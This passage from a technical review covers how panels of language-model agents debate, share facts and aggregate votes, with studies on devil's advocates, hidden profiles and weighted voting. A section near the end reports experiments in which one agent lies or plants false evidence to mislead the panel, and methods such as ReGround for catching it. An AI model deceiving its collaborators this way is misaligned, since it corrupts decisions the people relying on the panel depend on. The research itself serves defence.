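The rise from 36% to 50% is the largest gain from assigned dissent in any of these experiments with language models. The smaller steps are less certain, because the number of intermediate questions varied between 30 and 43, so the rows don't compare the same discussions. The gain from adjusting the tone was also only five percentage points.

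The choice of questions also favours the advocate. The benchmark contains questions selected because models find them hard, and GPT-4o alone answered only 32% of them correctly. If a group is right 36% of the time before anyone objects, the required ratio falls to about 0.6, so even indiscriminate objections can help if enough of the agents who change their minds choose the right option. On ordinary questions, where the group is usually right, the same advocate could lower accuracy, but Wang and colleagues' results don't show whether it would.

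Silent agreement was a poor sign of error. In MedAgents, an earlier multi-agent system, agents agreed silently on 64.0% of all MedQA questions and on 61.9% of those they got wrong. In MDAgents, another multi-agent system, the figures were 61.0% and 68.1%. An advocate that intervenes whenever nobody objects will therefore interrupt many correct discussions.

The full system averaged 32.8% across nine sets of hard medical questions, compared with 25.3% for a vote over repeated GPT-4o answers. Nearly half of that lead came from one set, PubMedQA, and the vote did slightly better on the medical questions from MMLU. The comparison also didn't give both methods the same amount of computation, so it doesn't show that an advocate is a better use of tokens than more votes.

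Two published cases show that the effect of a challenge depends on the agent that makes the final decision. In one, the moderator chose a CT scan for a patient with a suspected blood clot in the lung. The catfish agent pointed out that the patient was pregnant and that the moderator hadn't considered the radiation, and the moderator switched to the correct test. In the other, the catfish agent also challenged a wrong answer, but the moderator kept it.

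### Telling every agent to resist the majority

*Free-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tells all the agents to be critical instead of appointing one opponent. Its prompt warns that malicious agents may be spreading wrong answers. Each agent must list its own reasoning steps, identify the specific errors in its peers' reasoning, check whether it made the same errors, and decide whether to change its answer. It may not use majority support as a reason to adopt an answer, and it must keep its own answer if it can't establish that the others are right.

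Free-MAD also replaces the final vote with a score. Every first answer gets 20 points. In the next round, an agent that keeps its answer adds 10 points to it, while an agent that switches takes 12.5 points from the old answer and gives 15 to the new one. Later rounds count for less. Cui and colleagues reason that agents told not to conform will switch only when they have found a better answer, so a switch is evidence for the new answer.

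In the shop case, the two agents that answer "certificate" give it 40 points at the start, and the other three give "database" 60. If agent 3 then switches to "certificate" and the rest keep their answers, "certificate" wins 75 to 67.5. With two options and one round of debate, this score always gives the same winner as a count that weights the first vote at 37.5% and the second at 62.5%.

The score therefore protects an answer that most agents held at first and some later abandoned. If four agents begin with "certificate" and two of them switch to "database", "database" wins a final vote by three to two, but "certificate" still wins on points by 75 to 60. The same rule works against a lone correct agent. If only one agent begins with "certificate" and persuades two others, "certificate" wins the final vote by three to two but loses on points by 60 to 75.

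Cui and colleagues tested the prompt and the score separately. Most of their panels had four agents, built on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, both from 2024. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks after one round and on six of them after two rounds.

| Prompt | One round, vote | One round, score | Two rounds, vote | Two rounds, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.1% | 61.4% | 62.7% | 69.2% |
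| Anti-conformity | 55.7% | 64.4% | 62.5% | 70.4% |

The score added between 6.5 and 8.7 percentage points. With a majority vote, the anti-conformity prompt added 1.7 points after one round and nothing after two. Its effect also varied by subject. After two rounds with a vote, it raised accuracy from 62.5% to 70.0% on one set of school mathematics problems but lowered it from 58.8% to 53.8% on competition mathematics. Each set had only 80 questions, so the gain was six questions and the loss was four.

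Even the score's advantage may come from how it breaks ties. When a panel of four ties, the usual vote picks an answer at random or takes the first one, whereas the score can use the agents' earlier answers. Since the score partly counts first answers, the obvious comparison is with a vote on first answers alone, which wasn't among the four combinations tested. Wu, Song and colleagues also object that Free-MAD judges reasoning by changes in the agents' answers, which can't show whether the reasoning is correct.

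Telling agents to find errors can lead them to make false accusations. In one published transcript, an agent criticized a peer for saying that 196 has nine divisors instead of eight. Nine is correct, and the agent eventually gave that answer itself. On a panel given this instruction, a correct minority agent could face invented objections as well as the majority's disagreement.

Other general instructions have done no better. Wynn and colleagues asked their agents to maximize a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This didn't significantly reduce switches from right to wrong answers, however many peers agreed with the agent, and in many cases it increased them. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, the instruction to judge independently suppressed helpful changes of answer along with harmful ones.

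### Whether models can keep to an assigned position

Early models couldn't reliably defend a position even when instructed to. In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) gave groups of five GPT-3.5-Turbo agents different nationalities and had them discuss questions about international relations. They told some groups to collaborate and others to debate and stand firm in their beliefs.

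The agents told to stand firm were less consistent on two measures. They spoke as a different nationality in 3.12% of messages, compared with 0.26% in collaboration. Afterwards, 15.59% of their private opinions matched neither their first opinion nor anything said in the discussion, compared with 8.85% after collaboration. As intended, agents that opened a debate changed their first opinion less often than those that opened a collaboration. But even in debates where all five agents began with the same opinion, 29% ended with a different one, so much of the inconsistency was not caused by pressure from a majority. These figures come from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is long out of date, so they are mainly of historical interest.

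Newer models can still drop a role, though for a different reason. *When Roles Fail* (2026) assigns models to argue for a charitable or a critical reading of political statements and gives them relevant facts. A single contradicting fact was enough to make models stop arguing the charitable reading, but they kept to the critical role more reliably. Mistral Large tended to abandon the charitable role, while Claude Sonnet switched to arguing the other side.

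Some disobedience of this sort could be helpful in a devil's advocate. An advocate that stops objecting when the facts support the majority would spoil fewer right answers, which is what the break-even condition requires. But the facts in its prompt can be misleading. In the shop case, the incident report points towards the database, so an advocate assigned to defend the certificate might give up the correct answer after reading it. If it then argues for the database, the panel will appear to have been challenged when it was not. A developer should check which side the advocate argued before treating its failure to change the panel's answer as evidence for the majority.

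An agent can also keep its position without contributing anything. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, gave agents a stubborn persona in discussions of ethical dilemmas and news. The agents' positions stayed much further apart than under the default prompt, but the number of facts that survived the discussion hardly changed. A panel can therefore still appear divided at the end of a discussion even though it has lost the evidence that made the disagreement useful.

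### Finding the agent that already disagrees

If the agents' sealed first answers differ, the developer doesn't need to assign one of them to dissent. As in the Delphi method, the program can ask the minority for its reasons and have the majority respond to them before anyone votes again. Reading a model's internal states can't replace this step, because Ni and Zou found that agents can represent a premise without holding the answer it supports.

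Of the three approaches, using real dissenters has the best support, although most of that support comes from studies of people. Authentic dissent did better than every form of devil's advocacy in Nemeth's experiment, and the groups in Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' study did best when a member really favoured the right candidate. Real dissenters can also be expected to have an advantage because they reached their answer from the question or their own evidence, while an advocate may have to pick an alternative because it was told to object. No experiment here compares the three approaches on the same panel of language models.

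An assigned advocate ranks second, based on one medical system tested on unusually hard questions. General permission to disagree adds almost no overhead, but its measured effect on accuracy is small and inconsistent. Such permission makes most sense where agents hide their views, as they did in the teams that Mansuri and colleagues instructed to value cohesion.

Giving a real minority more time doesn't remove the break-even condition, so the extra time should go to evidence that others can check.

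*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studies language models that either supply counterarguments in human groups or mediate on behalf of a dissenting member. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes a devil's-advocate prompt for human groups choosing among job applicants. The model must name the current consensus, pick a rival candidate, and argue for that candidate in at most 75 words, using attributes that a particular participant has and inventing none.

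Those limits would also suit an advocate among agents, which a unanimous panel may need because it has no real dissenter. The advocate could name one specific alternative answer and one fact that would help decide between it and the panel's answer. If the fact can't be checked, or the check supports the panel, the original answer stands. Before relying on the advocate, a developer can test it on questions with known answers and count how many correct and incorrect majority answers it overturns.

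## Bringing out facts that only one agent holds

A panel can be unanimous and wrong because no single agent has enough facts to find the right answer. Protecting dissenters doesn't help such a panel, since it has none. The necessary facts are split among the agents' prompts, so the agents have to share them in discussion to find the right answer.

Such a task is a hidden profile, like the hiring decisions described earlier. Stasser and Titus introduced the design in 1985 to study how groups of people pool information. In a small version, four agents choose between options A and B. All four know the same three facts in favour of B, and each also knows one fact in favour of A that the others don't. If the facts have equal weight, each agent sees three facts for B and one for A, so all four choose B. Together, though, they hold four facts for A and three for B.

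Sharing only some of the facts hardly helps. After one agent posts its fact, the other three still see B ahead, three to two. After three agents have posted, the fourth sees A ahead, but the three who posted see a tie. A majority favours A only when all four agents have posted. If each agent posts its fact 80% of the time, all four do so in only 41% of discussions.

### Why people leave out unshared facts

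Groups of people are bad at bringing out facts that only one member holds. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a 2012 meta-analysis which found that groups discussed far more shared than unshared information. It also found that groups whose members each had only some of the facts were less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full facts.

Groups discuss shared facts more than unshared ones partly by chance. If each of four people has a 40% chance of mentioning each fact they know, a fact all four know comes up in 87% of discussions, and a fact only one knows comes up in 40%. Repetition then makes the shared facts seem more important. People also look for support for the option they first preferred, and they usually don't know which of their facts the others lack.

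Discussion helps people somewhat. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, ran three hidden profiles with 96 people in groups of four. The share of participants choosing the right option rose from 12.5% before a 15-minute chat to 38.5% after it. When participants had all the facts from the start, 60.4% chose correctly.

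### How groups of language models do

Li and colleagues then built HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks, and presented it at the ICML conference in 2026. They designed three tasks by hand, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the other 57. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents answered correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share of the facts.

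In one task, four community leaders must decide where to evacuate a village. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These facts rule out the bridge only when combined. The other two leaders hold a similar pair of facts about the tunnel to East Town, which leaves North Hill as the answer. None of the four can tell from their own fact alone that it is decisive.

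Fifteen models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families took the test. After discussion, agents chose the right option 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% with all the facts. GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy with all the facts reliably predicted how well its groups did.

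More discussion and more agents didn't solve the problem. On the three hand-designed tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10.8% after five rounds to 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20. Discussion added 35 percentage points to accuracy in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven, but the gain didn't shrink steadily as groups grew, and the larger groups worked on different tasks.

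These scores come from a demanding setup in which the prompt limited each message to one or two sentences and didn't tell agents that their facts differed. The tasks were selected to mislead individual agents, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary questions have this structure.

Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models in August 2026. Groups of four agents decided between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property, with 400 episodes per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option by majority in about 85% of episodes. Groups of other Claude models did so in 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. These lower rates are worse than chance because the shared facts point to the wrong option. A strong model can therefore overcome much of the problem without a special procedure, but Mythos 5 groups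 still failed to choose the better option by majority in about one episode in seven.

### Facts that disappear during discussion

A fact can also drop out of the discussion after an agent has posted it. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan and colleagues, June 2026) introduced DelibTrace, a method for tracking this loss. It breaks the background of an issue into short factual statements and marks a statement as critical if omitting it could change a reader's judgment. Each agent receives some of the facts and an assigned position. After each of three rounds, a judge model records which facts and positions appear in the agents' messages.

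The researchers used 710 ethical dilemmas and 1,044 news topics. When all agents read one another's messages, the share of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned in the last round was as follows:

| Model | Ethical dilemmas | News |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3% | 71.5% |

Some of this loss would have happened without discussion. When GPT-4.1 agents wrote three rounds about the news without reading one another's writing, they dropped 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% in discussion. The facts that survived were more general than those that were lost, so a precise detail, such as the minute a certificate expired, is probably especially likely to be lost.

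The agents' positions also converged. In 59% to 76% of cases, their final majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly. When people largely agreed on a dilemma and a single agent with the full background judged it correctly, the group still judged it incorrectly 19.2% of the time. Lost facts may not explain all of these errors, because the agents in the groups also started with partial information and assigned positions.

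Mixing different models in a panel slowed the loss of critical facts but did not stop it. On news topics, a panel of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of these facts, while a panel of three GPT models kept 35.7%.

A fact left out of the last message is still in the transcript, and a good summary has to omit something. The omission matters most when later agents, or the person making the decision, read only the latest messages. Wan and colleagues suggest keeping a shared ledger of evidence, but they didn't test one.

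### Getting the facts posted

Asking agents to share what they know only partly solves the problem. On the three hand-designed tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Agents that had all the facts from the start scored 73.3%.

Li and colleagues tested stronger measures on 18 tasks:

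| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's facts go into its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the last procedure, the program attached the facts itself, so agents had no choice about what to disclose. Their high scores show that they could use the facts once they had them, and that ordinary discussion failed mainly because agents never shared them. Attaching facts automatically is the best fix when the program has a list of every agent's facts, though in that case one agent could often read the whole list. It is harder to do when each agent has searched thousands of log entries and must judge which ones matter.

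The exchange procedure leaves that judgment to the agents. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from sharing facts and how much from looking for objections.

It also doesn't test whether agents should list their facts before stating a preference. There is good reason to think they should, because the reasoning models in Mansuri and colleagues' study tended to share clues that supported their own answer. An agent that has already chosen B may leave out the one fact it has that supports A. Asking agents to list their facts first, including those that seem unimportant, takes little extra work.

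Assigning one agent to oppose the others is a less dependable way to draw out facts. Making one of four agents adversarial raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6% on the same kind of task.

A program can instead choose which agent to ask and what to ask for. In Consilience, Babu and colleagues' system, agents report after each message how likely they think each option is. A controller uses these reports and the transcript to choose the next step. It can have an agent challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, or supply a new fact. The controller sends requests for facts to the agent that has spoken least, because that agent is the most likely to have something left to share.

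Average accuracy on HiddenBench across 12 models was 83% with a controller that followed fixed rules, compared with about 26% for discussion in a fixed order. When the researchers removed one type of step at a time, accuracy fell most without the step that asks quiet agents to share facts, while removing the challenge to the leading answer had only a modest effect. The system can try several possible steps before choosing one, so it needs more computation than its final transcript suggests. A simpler version that always asks the quietest agent for a fact would be easy to build, but it would need its own test.

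### A shared record of facts, without the opinions

Once agents post facts, the system's designer must decide what else to allow in the shared record. He et al. compared several formats on HiddenBench, using four copies of Qwen3.8-27B. The last column shows how many independent agents could run on the same number of tokens.

| What agents share | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Free messages on a common board | 36.9% | 8.6 |
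| Answers and reasons, two rounds of debate | 68.8% | 8.8 |
| All their facts, with comments | 88.1% | 7.9 |
| Only their private facts | 95.9% | 6.2 |

The format with the least discussion was the most accurate and cost the least. On the board and in the debate, agents mostly shared conclusions drawn from partial facts, and other agents adopted those conclusions in place of the facts they lacked. In one published case, an argument in the shared record misled even an agent that held every fact.

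In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) explain why even honest opinions can be useless. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. Each type is equally likely, so both agents correctly report a 50% chance that the delivery matches the order. Combining their reports still gives 50%, but if they told each other the connector types, they would know whether the two match.

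They measure what such reports lose by comparing the best possible predictions from the reports with the best possible predictions from the facts:

$$\Delta_P = R^*(P^*) - R^*(U)$$

$P^*$ stands for the agents' exact probabilities, $U$ for the facts behind them, and $R^*$ for the lowest achievable prediction error (the expected negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome). In the connector case, $R^*$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, when the agents report only their probabilities, and zero when they share the facts. Reporting only probabilities does not raise $R^*$ when each agent has a separate sensor reading of the same machine and the sensors err independently, because a program can then combine the probabilities correctly.

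In a test with 60 product orders, combining probability reports gave the right answer in 44 cases, while forwarding the specifications gave it in all 60. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B reported their own probabilities exactly, so the errors came from the format and not from bad estimates. For a hidden profile, confidence scores and votes therefore can't replace the evidence.

### Assigning who knows what

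When a shared record becomes too long for every agent to read, the reading can be divided in advance. DocSweep is a task whose answer is spread over more documents than one agent can read. When He and colleagues let four agents organize themselves on this task, accuracy was only 20.0%, partly because the agents opened the same documents. Accuracy rose to 93.0% when three agents each read an assigned part and a fourth combined their findings.

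Another way to bring out these facts is to have one agent read everything. In a version of HiddenBench where each agent could read only one message, letting agents give their reading allowance to another agent raised accuracy from 49.6% to 67.7%. Appointing the reader in advance raised it to 86.3% at about half the cost. Agents left to organize themselves spent most of their tokens on negotiating and waiting. The other five models tested rarely or never gathered the facts in one place on their own, so developers shouldn't rely on agents to appoint a reader.

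Agents could also receive a directory that lists, for instance, agent 1 as able to search the server logs and agent 2 as having the customers' error messages. None of these experiments tests such a directory, but Chu and Shen show when directed questions are useful. One agent had an error code and another had a manual. When the agent with the manual had to send what it could without knowing the code, the panel answered 74 of 100 questions correctly within a small message limit. When the other agent sent the code first, the panel answered all 100 correctly. Sending the code gave no advantage when both agents already knew it, or when a compact format let the whole manual fit into one message. Some models also omit the code, as Gemma-4-E4B did in 32 of 50 exchanges.

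### When the lone source is wrong

Every hidden-profile task described so far rewards agents for believing an agent that reports something no other agent has seen. In practice, that agent may have misread a log or may be lying. Wan and colleagues found that one dishonest agent can get false claims into a panel's conclusions, and other work from 2026 examines whether a misaligned minority can shift a panel more broadly.

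Anthropic tested this danger separately. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a situation it couldn't observe. It relied on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decisions. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable, but it could notice contradictions between the reports. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

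Anthropic argues that no single level of trust can fix both faults. An agent that trusts everyone more will accept both true lone facts and lies more often. Suppose that 30 of 100 panels receive a true report that would correct a wrong answer, and 10 receive a false report that would spoil a right one. Accepting every report corrects 30 answers and spoils 10, accepting half at random corrects 15 and spoils 5, and rejecting them all changes nothing. If instead 10 reports are true and 30 are false, the best level of general trust is zero, which loses every true report. A check that passes 90% of true reports and 20% of false ones does better in both situations, with a net gain of 25 answers instead of 20 in the first and 3 instead of 0 in the second.

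The argument is sound, but the two experiments support it only indirectly, because neither changed how much a given model trusted its peers. Mythos 5 had the best result in both, so a better model can reduce both faults at once. Distrust may not be the main reason groups fail at hidden profiles, since HiddenBench agents used the facts well once the program disclosed them. One liar among four scouts is also an easy case. If two scouts told the same lie, a listener that excluded anyone contradicted by two others would exclude an honest scout.

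In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided medical and disaster reports among agents, gave one agent plausible false evidence, and put false facts into the shared background. Across seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, agents collaborating in the ordinary way answered 64.7% of questions correctly but identified the misleading agent only 14.3% of the time. Many questions did not depend on the false facts, so agents could answer correctly while those facts stayed in the record. In 100 medical cases where this happened, 43 of the broader treatment plans based on that record conflicted with plans based on the correct facts.

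Their method, ReGround, verifies evidence before agents rely on it. It looks for two agents whose facts conflict and asks the others for evidence on each side. It treats the agents with the least support as suspects, then checks their claims against the remaining evidence. Next, it removes from the shared background any facts that trusted agents contradict or can't support, adds the trusted agents' private facts, and answers the question using the resulting facts. In the published results, ReGround identified the misleading agent 58% of the time on average and answered 74% of questions correctly.

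The main test had exactly one misleading agent, which made verification easier. ReGround still raised performance from 45.2% to 60.8% when several agents held false evidence, and from 26.4% to 49.7% when the false evidence was spread across agents.

ReGround doesn't require a second agent to confirm every private fact. In a hidden profile, a rule that accepted only confirmed facts would delete the facts the panel needs. A contradiction is a better reason for suspicion than a lack of confirmation. In the shop case, agent 1 could post the log entry with the query that found it, and another agent could rerun the query. If no other agent has access to the server, the entry can stay in the record, marked as unconfirmed.

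## Deciding when to overrule the majority

Agents may still disagree after they have answered separately, read one another's reasons and posted their facts. The program must then return a single answer, which by default is the majority's. It should overrule the majority only when something other than the vote count suggests that the minority is right.

### What the vote margin shows

Suppose there are two options, both equally plausible beforehand, and each agent is independently right with probability $p$. A majority that leads by $m$ votes is right with probability

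$$\frac{p^m}{p^m + (1-p)^m}$$

If agents are right 60% of the time, a 3-to-2 majority is right 60% of the time, a 4-to-1 majority 77%, and a unanimous panel of five 88%. Only the difference in votes matters, so a 13-to-12 majority among twenty-five such agents is no more reliable than a 3-to-2 majority among five.

Correlated errors make a large lead less informative. In an earlier example, the evidence misled all five agents on a fifth of the questions. Those agents are right 68% of the time on average, so the formula predicts that a 4-to-1 majority is right 91% of the time and a unanimous panel 98%. The actual figures are 79% and 80%, because the agents agree as readily on wrong answers to the misleading questions as on right answers to the others. Instead of using the formula, a developer should therefore test the agents on questions with known answers and count how often the majority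 is right at each margin.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that when agents are independent and equally accurate, no rule that uses only their votes beats the majority on average. Overruling the majority requires more information, such as a test of the answers or a record of which agents are usually right.

### Testing every answer before voting

For some questions, a program can test an answer directly by running proposed code, putting a solution back into its equation, or passing a proof to a proof checker. One correct agent is then enough if the program tests every distinct answer before counting votes. Among five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time, at least one is right on 99% of questions, but the majority is right on only 68.3%. With the shared errors in the earlier panel example, a perfect test would still raise accuracy from 65.8%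 to 87.3%.

Even a mediocre test can outweigh a large majority. Suppose a panel splits four to one between two answers, one of them correct, and based on past results, the majority has a 77% chance of being right. A test passes 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and its mistakes are independent. If the minority's answer passes and the majority's fails, that result is four times as likely if the minority is right (0.8 × 0.5) as if the majority is right (0.5 × 0.2), so the minority's chance of being right rises from 23% to 54%. With a test that passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the same result would raise it to 98%.

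The assumption of independent mistakes can fail when an agent writes the test. If three agents misread a specification and one of them writes tests from the same misreading, those tests will pass the wrong code and reject the right code. Tests that come with the task avoid this problem.

Psychologists use the phrase "truth wins" for groups that need only one correct member to reach the right answer. *The more the merrier?* explains that this happens on highly demonstrable problems, where members who failed to find a correct solution can still recognize one when somebody proposes it. On less demonstrable problems, the group may never converge on the right answer even though a member has it. Laughlin (2011), in *Group Problem Solving*, surveys research of this kind, including studies in which groups infer a rule or decode letters into numbers.

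A group doesn't always adopt the answer of its one correct member. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared four-person groups with sets of four people working alone on problems that required them to infer a rule. The groups found correct rules about as well as the second-best individual, and rejected implausible ones as well as the best individual. Rejection is probably easier because one counterexample refutes a rule, whereas no number of examples proves it. Similarly, a program can use tests to eliminate wrong answers even when it can't confirm the correct one.

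Among people, good arguments often win others over to a correct minority view. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave people arguments against their own answers to reasoning problems, and many switched to the correct answer. Language models can be poorer judges of arguments. GPT-4o, for example, adopted wrong answers that came with plausible reasoning. The program should therefore run the test itself rather than rely on the correct agent to persuade the others. In the shop case, it could look up the certificate's expiry date and restore the old database setting on a copy of the site.

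### Weighting votes by skill or confidence

If no test is available, the program can give more weight to agents that are usually right. Ai and colleagues derive the best weights for independent agents with known accuracies. With $K$ options, an agent that is right with probability $x$ gets the weight

$$w = \log\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}$$

With two options, an agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The stronger agent outweighs four weaker ones, whose weights total 1.62. With four options, the weights are 3.30 and 1.50, so three weaker agents that agree outweigh the stronger one. Agreement counts for more with four options because independent agents seldom pick the same wrong option out of three. Real models often pick the same wrong option, so these weights can give their agreement too much credit.

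Measuring accuracy directly requires an answer key, but Ai and colleagues also estimate it from how often the agents agree. Suppose one agent agrees with each of two others on 58% of two-option questions, and those two agree with each other on 52%. If all three are independent and better than chance, the first must be 90% accurate and the other two 60%. However, two models with the same blind spots also agree often, so the method can overestimate their accuracy.

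They tested the method on panels of four models, one each from the GPT, Qwen, Llama and Phi families. All of these models are now old. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the strongest panel (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4). In UltraFeedback, the models choose the better of two replies. In ARMMAN, they predict whether a woman enrolled in an Indian maternal health programme will listen to her next automated call.

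| Dataset | Majority vote | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| MMLU | 89.3 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| ARMMAN | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

The gains are small but consistent. Across 16 panels and three datasets, one version of the estimated weights beat the majority vote in 47 of 48 cases. It also beat the majority vote when pairs of models came from the same family. On MMLU, the weights corrected 1,821 answers and made 659 correct answers wrong. Shared mistakes remained the main obstacle. On the 13,886 MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, weighting raised accuracy only from 17.2% to 24.8%.

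The program can also weight each vote by the agent's confidence in that answer, which helps only if agents are surer when they are right. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence by the probabilities a model assigned to its own words. In its essay-scoring debates, one agent argued for a score and another criticized the argument. The probabilities ranked sound reasoning above critically flawed reasoning about 80% of the time for the first agent but only 63% for the critic, where chance would give 50%. The same confidence level can therefore be stronger evidence of sound reasoning in one role than in another.

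Confidence is also least reliable after a discussion, because agents can be very sure of wrong answers they have just adopted, as Hu and Qu's agents were. A program that uses confidence should take it from the agents' sealed first answers and check it against known results for each agent and role.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

Confidence can fail to identify the right answer even when everyone reports it accurately. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) shows this with two questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). In the paper's idealized model, people reason perfectly from what they know, yet both questions produce the same votes and confidence levels.

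| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Answer yes | 67%, who are 67% sure | 67%, who are 67% sure |
| Answer no | 33%, who are 83% sure | 33%, who are 83% sure |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Answer with more votes than predicted | No | Yes |

No rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right, but a rule that also uses people's predictions of one another's answers can. In the model, people know that 95% would answer yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 67% if it weren't. They don't know which is true, so they predict a figure in between, and the actual 67% falls below their average prediction. For Columbia, 67% would answer yes if it were the capital and 17% if it weren't, so the actual 67% is above the average prediction.

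The surprisingly popular rule is a procedure for deciding when to overrule the majority. It asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how the others will answer, then selects the answer that gets more votes than predicted. A minority answer can win this way. For example, people who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania also tend to know that many others don't, so they predict fewer votes for it.

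In tests on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where most people predicted a roughly even split in the answers, which left little basis for overruling the majority.

The rule has shown smaller gains in forecasting. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) tested it on students' predictions of American football games. The rule was right on 51.4% of games and the majority on 53.9%. Among students who had done well on a football quiz, the rule led by 60.2% to 59.0%. It also led by about three percentage points among people who predicted the 2018 US elections and had scored high on a political quiz. These differences amount to only a few games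 or races.

The evidence from language models is mixed, and it comes from a modified version of the rule. Ai and colleagues calculated the models' predictions of one another's answers from how often those answers had occurred together across the whole dataset, rather than asking the models for predictions. This version beat the majority vote with 15 of the 16 panels on UltraFeedback, but with only four on ARMMAN and none on MMLU. They prove that, for independent agents that do no worse than chance, this version gives the right answer a smaller expected lead than majority voting does.

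That doesn't quite test the original idea, which relies on people who know about Harrisburg to predict that most others will get the question wrong. Average agreement over thousands of questions can't show that most models will get a particular question wrong. A developer could ask each agent directly for a prediction, but models that share a gap in their knowledge may fail to predict the errors it causes.

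Ai and colleagues' variant, the inverse surprisingly popular rule, calculates the predictions from the answers that agents didn't give. With two options, this in effect gives more weight to agents that usually agree with the rest. The rule beat the majority vote in 46 of the 48 cases, but it usually did slightly worse than the estimated weights and has the same weakness when models share mistakes.

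### A model as judge

All these rules count answers as votes without using the arguments behind them. The simplest way to use the arguments is to show them to another model, the judge, and have it choose an answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, tried this on the output of four multi-agent systems built from small Llama and Qwen models. Averaged over four benchmarks, the judge's accuracy ranged from 1.1 percentage points below the majority vote's to 0.1 above it.

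Their own method, AgentAuditor, has a model examine only the points where the arguments diverge:

1. A program divides each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps with similar meanings. The arguments then form a tree that forks wherever they diverge.
2. At the first fork, an auditor model reads the last few shared steps and the next few steps on each branch. It looks for wrong calculations, gaps in logic and unsupported assumptions, then picks a branch.
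3. The auditor does the same at each later fork until it reaches an answer. It can keep more than one branch open, so that one early misjudgment doesn't discard the right answer.

In one example, three agents had to work out how many pizzas Kate should buy for six friends. One agent added the cheese and pepperoni slices together before converting them to pizzas, although the two kinds of pizza were cut into different numbers of slices. Another counted Kate as a seventh eater. Both errors are easy to miss in a fluent solution, but they stand out when that solution is compared with a branch that doesn't make them.

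The tree merges three repetitions of one argument into a single branch, but the auditor's prompt still shows how many agents support each branch. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the auditor on forks with known answers, where the branch with more agents was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so that the auditor couldn't learn to simply pick that branch.

The table compares three methods on GSM8K. The last column gives each method's break-even share, calculated with the break-even condition for devil's advocates. A method does more harm than good if the majority is right on more than this share of the questions that at least one agent got right.

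| Method | Right majorities kept | Right minorities chosen | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads all the arguments | 89.6% | 6.7% | 39% |
| Model solves the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% | 60% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 96% |

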